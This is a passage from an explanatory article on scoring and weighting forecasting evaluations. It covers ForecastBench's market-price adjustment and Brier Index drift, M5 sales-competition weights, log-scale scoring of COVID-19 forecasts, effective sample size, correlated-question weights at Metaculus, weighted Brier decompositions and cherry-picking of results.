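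Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None was significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi and the superforecasters were better in uncorrected tests, which is reasonable evidence because other people had singled them out beforehand. The test compares entries with the due-date price, so even a perfect copy of the price in the prompt would tend to do worse. Dominus therefore overstates the result by describing the 442 as worse than the price they were handed.

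Murphy made a similar comparison on both kinds of question, using a baseline with no language model. The baseline forecast is the market price on market questions and a historical base rate on dataset questions. On 400 questions from late 2025, the baseline scored 69.9. Of the four AI systems Murphy tested, only Murphy's own was significantly better, by 3.4 points. Its advantage was 4.5 points on dataset questions and a statistically insignificant 2.3 on market questions.

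Murphy's overall score contains another implicit weight because it averages the two Brier Indexes rather than the two Brier scores. The index uses a square root, so the same reduction in Brier score improves it more when the score is already low. At the Brier scores Murphy's system achieved, a small reduction counts about 2.3 times as much on market questions as on dataset questions.

A forecaster can be accurate without adding information beyond the market price, so *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* measured the added information. It compared a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone with one that uses both the price and the forecast. The second model's improvement in log score shows how much the forecast adds. Across 25 rounds, language models added about 0.001 per question, with no upward trend, while the superforecasters added about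 0.09 in their one round.

That contrast probably exaggerates the superforecasters' insight. The preprint seems to use the older price as its baseline, and the superforecasters could read up to ten days of news that came out after that price was set. On almost the same questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.131 and the due-date price 0.100, while the superforecasters scored between 0.083 and 0.087. Their advantage over the due-date price was therefore less than half their advantage over the older price. The preprint's main figure for AI also comes from ForecastBench's standard models. Systems that outside teams submitted, often with search tools, added slightly more, but the difference was fragile.

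### Why the superforecasters' index fell

Between 9 April and 10 August 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. The fall came from the way ForecastBench converts adjusted scores to the Brier Index. It first adds C, the average difficulty of all the market questions, so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score:

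index = (1 − √(adjusted score + C)) × 100.

C rose by 37% as harder questions entered the pool. The table combines the published indexes with Dominus's figures, and its last row follows from the formula.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty, C | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Leading AI's index | 75.8 | 76.6 |
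| Leading AI's adjusted score | +0.002 | −0.022 |

The adjusted scores show that the superforecasters' performance did not change, while the leading AI went from slightly worse than the due-date price to clearly better. The change in ranking was therefore real, at least for this set of questions, and not a result of the drift. The index alone makes it look as if AI had barely improved and the superforecasters had got worse. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score alongside the score a forecaster would get by copying the price.

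### When the adjustment is neutral

Subtracting the market's Brier score makes comparisons fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Suppose a forecaster's Brier score is 0.04 lower than the market's on questions where the market is unsure, and equal to the market's on questions that are nearly settled. If half the questions are uncertain, the adjusted score is −0.02. If only a quarter are, it is −0.01, although the forecaster is just as skilled.

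Dominus found that this condition doesn't hold. When the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only 0.067 higher. But the market's score depends on the outcome, so this comparison can make cautious forecasters look better than they are, much as the forecaster's dilemma does for extreme ones.

Dominus therefore also grouped questions by how far the price was from 50%, which forecasters can see in advance. Compared with the market, the average forecaster did best where the price was closest to 50% and worst where it was close to 0% or 100%. The difference between these two groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' advantage over the market. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically tied with it, the difference was only 0.013.

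This hardly distorted the comparison with the superforecasters. They had more questions with middling prices and fewer that were almost settled, and the effects nearly cancelled out. Using the pattern from the 90 stronger entries, Dominus estimated that correcting for the mix would change the superforecasters' adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Cassi's is −0.0220, so the correction closes only about an eighth of the gap. The check covers only market questions and only difficulty as measured by price. It doesn't test the longer chain of comparisons behind the dataset scores.

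### What the score would teach a model

A model that tried to maximise its score on market questions would learn to stay close to the price. Its forecasts would still be honest. Suppose the price is typically off by 5 percentage points and the model's own estimate by 15, with independent errors. The most accurate combination then gives the price 90% of the weight and the model's estimate 10%. If the price is 60% and the model's own estimate is 70%, its best forecast is 61%.

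In this example, that research improves the expected Brier score by only 0.00025 compared with copying the price. Replacing the ten-day-old price with the current one improves the score by 0.0076 on average, about 30 times as much. After learning to copy, a model would therefore gain most by learning to look up a newer price.

An early version of ForecastBench encouraged copying more directly. Until a market question resolved, the benchmark scored forecasts against the platform's current forecast. A model that estimated an 80% chance of an event, but predicted that the platform's forecast would stay at 50%, would have got the best provisional score by submitting 50%.

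The Brier score also rewards the model little for improving forecasts of rare events, as Paleka and colleagues illustrate. This matters on ForecastBench because about half of its market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Correcting a price of 4% to a true 1% improves the expected score only an eleventh as much as correcting a price of 50% to a true 60%, even though the 4% price overstated the risk fourfold.

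Developers already use the price this way. Murphy's system starts from the market price because doing so substantially improves its market score. Dominus found leading entries in which up to 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Their developers don't publish enough detail to show whether the systems copied the price or reached the same number independently.

Following a good market price is sensible for someone who just wants the most accurate probability. But it doesn't help with questions that have no market, which Good Judgment's clients often ask. Without the price, ForecastBench's own models did barely better than saying 50% every time. A separate leaderboard ranks models that don't receive prices, but the institute has told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

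## How should weights be chosen and checked?

ForecastBench's even split between market and dataset questions is defensible, but so are other splits, and choosing between them requires deciding what the score is for. A weight can reflect how often people will ask a kind of question, how serious an error on it would be, or which ability the test is supposed to measure, and these purposes often conflict.

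Suppose a medical assistant will get 990 questions about minor complaints for every 10 about emergencies, and an error about an emergency does 50 times as much harm as one about a minor complaint. Weighting by frequency alone gives emergencies 1% of the total weight, while weighting by frequency multiplied by harm gives them 34%. If the test is meant to measure how well the assistant handles emergencies, they should get all the weight.

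The mix of questions in the test matters too. The importance weighting described earlier corrects for it, and multiplying by the cost of an error gives each question a weight proportional to

(share of its kind in use × cost of an error) / share of its kind in the test.

If half the test questions are about emergencies, each one should count only about half as much as a question about a minor complaint. Emergencies are already 50 times as common in the test as in real use, which cancels out the greater harm from mistakes on them.

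The questions people ask and how well models answer them also change over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared ways of predicting which of several language models would do best on new data. Methods that used the dates of past results picked the best model more often than pooling all the results did. The paper recommends either extrapolating the trend or giving recent samples more weight.

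### Sales forecasts weighted by revenue

The M5 competition, which ran on Kaggle in 2020, asked for forecasts of Walmart's daily sales over 28 days. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how the organisers scored 42,840 series at 12 levels of detail. Level 1 was a single series, the total number of items sold, and level 12 had 30,490 series, one for each product in each store. The organisers put the errors on a common scale by comparing them with those of a simple forecast on past data, then weighted each series by its recent revenue.

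Revenue adds up to the same total at every level, so each level got a twelfth of the weight. The one series for total sales therefore counted as much as all 30,490 series at level 12 combined. Levels 1 to 9, which run from total sales down to departments within stores, had only 154 series but 75% of the weight.

Makridakis and colleagues saw no obvious reason to weight the levels unequally, since the competition didn't focus on a particular business decision. But a manager who restocks shelves needs forecasts for individual products, and those forecasts, at levels 10 to 12, had only a quarter of the weight. Revenue is also only a rough guide to the cost of an error. Strawberries and batteries might bring in the same amount, but overestimating demand for strawberries can cost more because the unsold ones spoil.

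The weights rewarded methods that forecast totals well. The second-place team forecast each product in each store, then scaled the results to follow the trend in separate forecasts for the top five levels. Among the top 50 teams, it ranked first at four of the upper levels but 48th or 49th at all three product levels. Makridakis and colleagues also ranked the methods on every series separately and averaged the ranks, so that all series counted equally. In this ranking, the second-place team was below a standard benchmark that it had beaten by 21% on the official score.

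### Epidemics on two scales

One kind of series can dominate an aggregate score even if nobody chooses weights. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) studied seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations over 92 weeks. They scored the forecasts with a close relative of the CRPS, which gives larger penalties where the numbers are larger.

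For case forecasts two weeks ahead, the typical penalty grew in proportion to the expected number of cases raised to the power 0.88, so a place expecting 10,000 cases contributed about 57 times as much to the average as one expecting 100. When Bosse and colleagues took the logarithm of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them, the smaller place counted about 1.4 times as much as the larger one, according to their fitted line.

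The log scale measures relative errors, so forecasting 1,000 cases when 2,000 occur is as bad as forecasting 10 when 20 occur. It also penalizes low forecasts more heavily, relative to high ones, than the natural scale does. If there are 1,000 cases, forecasts of 2,000 and 500 are equally wrong on the log scale, but on the natural scale the first is off by 1,000 and the second by only 500. The natural scale penalized models most when they kept predicting growth after a peak. Missing the start of a new wave, when numbers were still low, mattered more on the log scale.

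The combined forecast that the organisers recommend to the public ranked first on both scales, but other models changed rank. A model that had often overshot moved up, and a simple baseline moved down. The models' order on any single forecast usually changed little, so most of the change came from how much each location and week counted.

Someone who has to find hospital beds has good reason to care most about places with many cases, but the log scale is more useful for early warning. Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts on both the natural and log scales, as *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* later did for England.

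Zero has no logarithm, so forecasters who score on the log scale usually add a small constant to every number before taking logs, and the choice of constant affects how much each place counts. Bosse and colleagues added 1. When they tried 0.001, the smallest places counted most, and when they tried ten times the median count, the weights looked much like those on the natural scale.

Taking the logarithm of the penalty, instead of the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, makes the score improper, much as the square root did for the Brier Index. In a simulation where the correct forecast had a spread of 1, a forecaster scored best by reporting a spread of 0.9.

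### The price of unequal weights

Unequal weights usually make a score noisier. If the scores on different questions are independent and equally variable, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

questions. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size. Suppose ten of 100 questions have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 190 and their squares to 1,090, so the effective sample size is 190²/1,090, or about 33. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average rises from 0.030 to 0.052.

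The plain average measures something different from the weighted average, so it isn't necessarily better. A forecaster who scores 0.10 on the light questions and 0.30 on the heavy ones has a plain average of 0.12 and a weighted average of 0.205. If the heavy questions are as important as their weights imply, the plain average is misleading, no matter how precise it is.

A better solution is to write more of the important questions. The ten heavy questions have 53% of the weight, so 53 questions like them and 47 others, all weighted equally, would have almost exactly the same balance and an effective sample size of 100.

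The M5 competition had 42,840 series, but its effective sample size was at most 68. The effective sample size would have been 68 if all the series within each level had equal weight; differences in revenue made it smaller. The series also weren't independent, since those at the upper levels are sums of those at the lower ones.

Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, tested how much this mattered. They took two versions of the method that most top teams used and scored them on five 28-day periods. One version forecasts a day at a time and uses each forecast as an input to the next. The other forecasts all 28 days directly. The table gives the errors for the competition's final test period and the practice period just before it.

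| | Day by day | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, practice period | 0.477 | 0.652 |
| Overall, final period | 0.660 | 0.510 |
| Total sales, practice period | 0.213 | 0.565 |
| Total sales, final period | 0.537 | 0.188 |
| Products in stores, practice period | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| Products in stores, final period | 0.867 | 0.872 |

The direct version's score of 0.510 would have beaten the winning team's 0.520. A month earlier, the direct version was far behind the day-by-day version. At the level of individual products in individual stores, where the average covers tens of thousands of series, the day-by-day version was better in all five periods. Ma and Fildes conclude that the final rankings were "somewhat of a lottery".

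### Correlated questions

Several questions can also depend on the same uncertainty. In 2024, Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a particular type of mpox before the end of the year. A forecaster who misjudged how far the virus would spread could be wrong on most of the questions.

If the scores on m questions all have a correlation of ρ with each other, the variance of their average is

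1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as large as it would be for independent questions. This factor is called the design effect. For 15 questions with a correlation of 0.5 it equals 8, so together they provide as much information as 15/8, or about 1.9, independent questions. Adding more countries would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2. With a correlation of 0.1, the 15 questions would be worth about 6.

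Metaculus lowers the weights of related questions for this reason. In its 2024 tournament for AI forecasters, each question in a group of N logically related ones got a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Three related questions count 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. A group of 64, such as one question for each team that could win a basketball championship, would count about 6 in total. Under the design effect formula, these totals are right if the correlation between questions is 0.5 in the group of three and about 0.16 in the group of 64. If the correlation were 0.5 in the larger group, its 64 questions together should count about 2. Metaculus acknowledges that reasonable people might choose different weights.

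The formula for effective sample size doesn't account for correlation between questions. If a test includes the same question 100 times and gives each copy a weight of 1/100, the formula still gives 100. Metaculus instead uses the sum of the weights as the number of questions in its significance tests, which correctly gives 1. But this works only if each weight reflects how much information the question adds. If an organiser doubles the weight of important questions, the sum rises without any new evidence.

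Lowering the weights can also conflict with the purpose of the score. A health agency might care equally about all 15 countries and want each to count fully. It can keep the full weights and still get a realistic margin of error by treating the 15 questions as one unit, for example by repeatedly drawing whole groups of questions at random and recalculating the score.

### Fix the weights before the outcomes are known

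Fixing the weights in advance keeps the score proper and stops organisers from picking weights that favour the result they want. In the M5 competition, the weights came from revenue in the last 28 days of the training data, so a surprise bestseller in the test period didn't gain weight. Metaculus worked out its method for correlated questions partway through a tournament but planned to assign weights at launch in the next one.

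Removing a forecast gives it a weight of zero, so the rule for removals should also be set first. Bosse and colleagues removed fewer than 0.2% of each model's forecasts, all extremely far from what happened, to show the effect of the log scale more clearly. They say that a normal evaluation should usually keep such forecasts. Removing them could let a model be disastrously wrong without hurting its score.

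### Report each kind of question separately

An overall score can change just because the mix of questions has changed. In the Metaculus results given earlier, the AI team's deficit against the professionals grew from 8.9 points in late 2024 to 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. But the 2024 questions were all yes-or-no, while the 2025 set also included multiple-choice and numerical questions. Metaculus reported the 2025 results separately.

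| Kind of question | Number | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 55 | −14.8 |
| Numerical | 21 | −23.2 |
| Multiple-choice | 17 | −32.9 |
| All | 93 | −20.0 |

On yes-or-no questions alone, the gap grew by 5.9 points instead of 11.1, so nearly half of the apparent decline came from the new kinds of question. Even the smaller change could be due to chance, since the margins of error were about 10 points in 2024 and probably at least as large for the 55 yes-or-no questions in 2025.

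Calibration needs the same treatment, since opposite errors can cancel in a pooled figure. The mix of questions can also affect comparisons between models. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, agreement was 15.4 points lower on questions with six right answers than on questions with one for the large Llama model discussed earlier, but only 5.6 points lower for a small one. If agreement is used to measure confidence, including more questions with several right answers could therefore change the apparent gap between the two models.

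### Try other reasonable weights

The next check is whether the ranking changes when the weights change. If forecaster A beats B by a on one kind of question and loses by b on another, they tie when the second kind has a share a/(a + b) of the weight. The table applies this formula to the top three M5 teams, splitting the 12 levels into two groups and averaging the published errors within each.

| Team | Levels 1 to 9 | Product levels | Official score (25% on products) | 75% on products |
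|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.385 | 0.926 | 0.520 | 0.791 |
| Second | 0.383 | 0.965 | 0.528 | 0.819 |
| Third | 0.410 | 0.914 | 0.536 | 0.788 |

Among the top 50 teams, the winner stays first as long as the product levels have between about 7% and 66% of the weight. The runner-up wins below that range, and the third-placed team wins above it. So the winner's lead is fairly robust to the choice of weights, though not to the choice of month. Readers learn more from a published range like this than from a statement that the ranking is "sensitive" or "robust".

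Metaculus found much larger changes when it lowered the weights of correlated questions. One of its own bots rose from 13th to 6th, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted as 1.5 questions instead of three. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus takes these swings as a sign of how much noise remains in the ranking. Testing whether the new order is more accurate would require a fresh set of questions.

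### Separate calibration from discrimination

A change of weights can make a forecaster's score worse for different reasons. The standard decomposition from the first section can tell them apart, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, extended it to weighted averages. For yes-or-no questions, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, the weighted Brier score is

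d̄(1 − d̄) + Σₖ Wₖ(fₖ − d̄ₖ)² − Σₖ Wₖ(d̄ₖ − d̄)².

Here Wₖ is the total weight of the questions that received forecast fₖ, d̄ₖ is the weighted share of those questions whose events happened, and d̄ is the weighted share for the whole set. The three terms are uncertainty, miscalibration and discrimination.

Suppose a forecaster answers 80 easy and 20 hard questions, giving each event a probability of either 90% or 20%. On the easy questions, 38 of the 40 events given 90% happen, as do 4 of the 40 given 20%. On the hard questions, 5 of the 10 events given each probability happen.

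| | Every question counts equally | Easy and hard each have half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Share that happened after a 90% forecast | 86% | 72.5% |
| Share that happened after a 20% forecast | 18% | 30% |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Miscalibration | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Discrimination | 0.116 | 0.045 |
| Brier score | 0.135 | 0.225 |

Giving the hard questions more weight worsens the score by 0.090. Miscalibration accounts for about 0.02 of this and lost discrimination for about 0.07. Adjusting the forecasts towards the observed frequencies could fix the miscalibration, but telling which hard events will happen requires better information. This check can't replace separate results for each kind of question, because the errors on easy and hard questions still nearly cancel in the first column.

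Merkle and Hartman applied the method to four forecasting systems in the US government tournament in which the Good Judgment Project competed. Each system made daily forecasts on the same 76 questions, and each question had equal weight regardless of how long it lasted. The Brier scores run from 0 to 2.

| System | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.198 | 0.353 |
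| 2 | 0.597 | 0.149 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 0.138 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.136 | 0.349 |

System 1 had the worst score but the best discrimination. If someone could remove all the miscalibration without losing any discrimination, System 1 would go from last to first. An organiser who wanted a system to develop further might reasonably choose it over System 2.

The components are less exact than they look in the table. The method groups similar forecasts, and rounding to the nearest 5 points instead of the nearest 10 changed System 2's discrimination and miscalibration by about 0.02 each. The questions also covered unrelated topics, so "yes" had no consistent meaning across them. Merkle and Hartman therefore shuffled the order of each question's possible answers 100 times and averaged the results. Their published intervals reflect only the variation from this shuffling, not how much the components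 would vary with a new set of questions.

### Choosing the main score in advance

One objection to all these checks is that they produce many numbers, and a developer can advertise whichever looks best. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much such selection can change rankings. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then picked the four most favorable datasets for each method. On those datasets, 46% of the methods came first and 77% reached the top three. Four is a typical number of datasets in published studies. Leaving out the other nine is an extreme form of weighting, but an evaluator with 20 sub-scores has a similar problem. If each sub-score independently has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is 64%.

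The usual approach is to choose one main score before the results are in and treat the rest as checks on it. Metaculus does this when it compares AI systems with professional forecasters. It picks the AI team using questions that the professionals didn't answer, then makes a single comparison on the questions that both answered. The sub-scores can still show where the AI team is weak, but they can't change which comparison decides the result.

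A score can be announced in advance and still be a poor one. The M5 organisers published theirs before the competition, but the ranking depended heavily on which 28 days they tested. Ma and Fildes recommend scoring future competitions over several periods, which an organiser can also announce in advance. Over their five periods, the best method on average forecast sales for each department in each store and then divided them among the products. Its average error was 0.563, against 0.608 and 0.612 for the two versions that traded places in the ranking.
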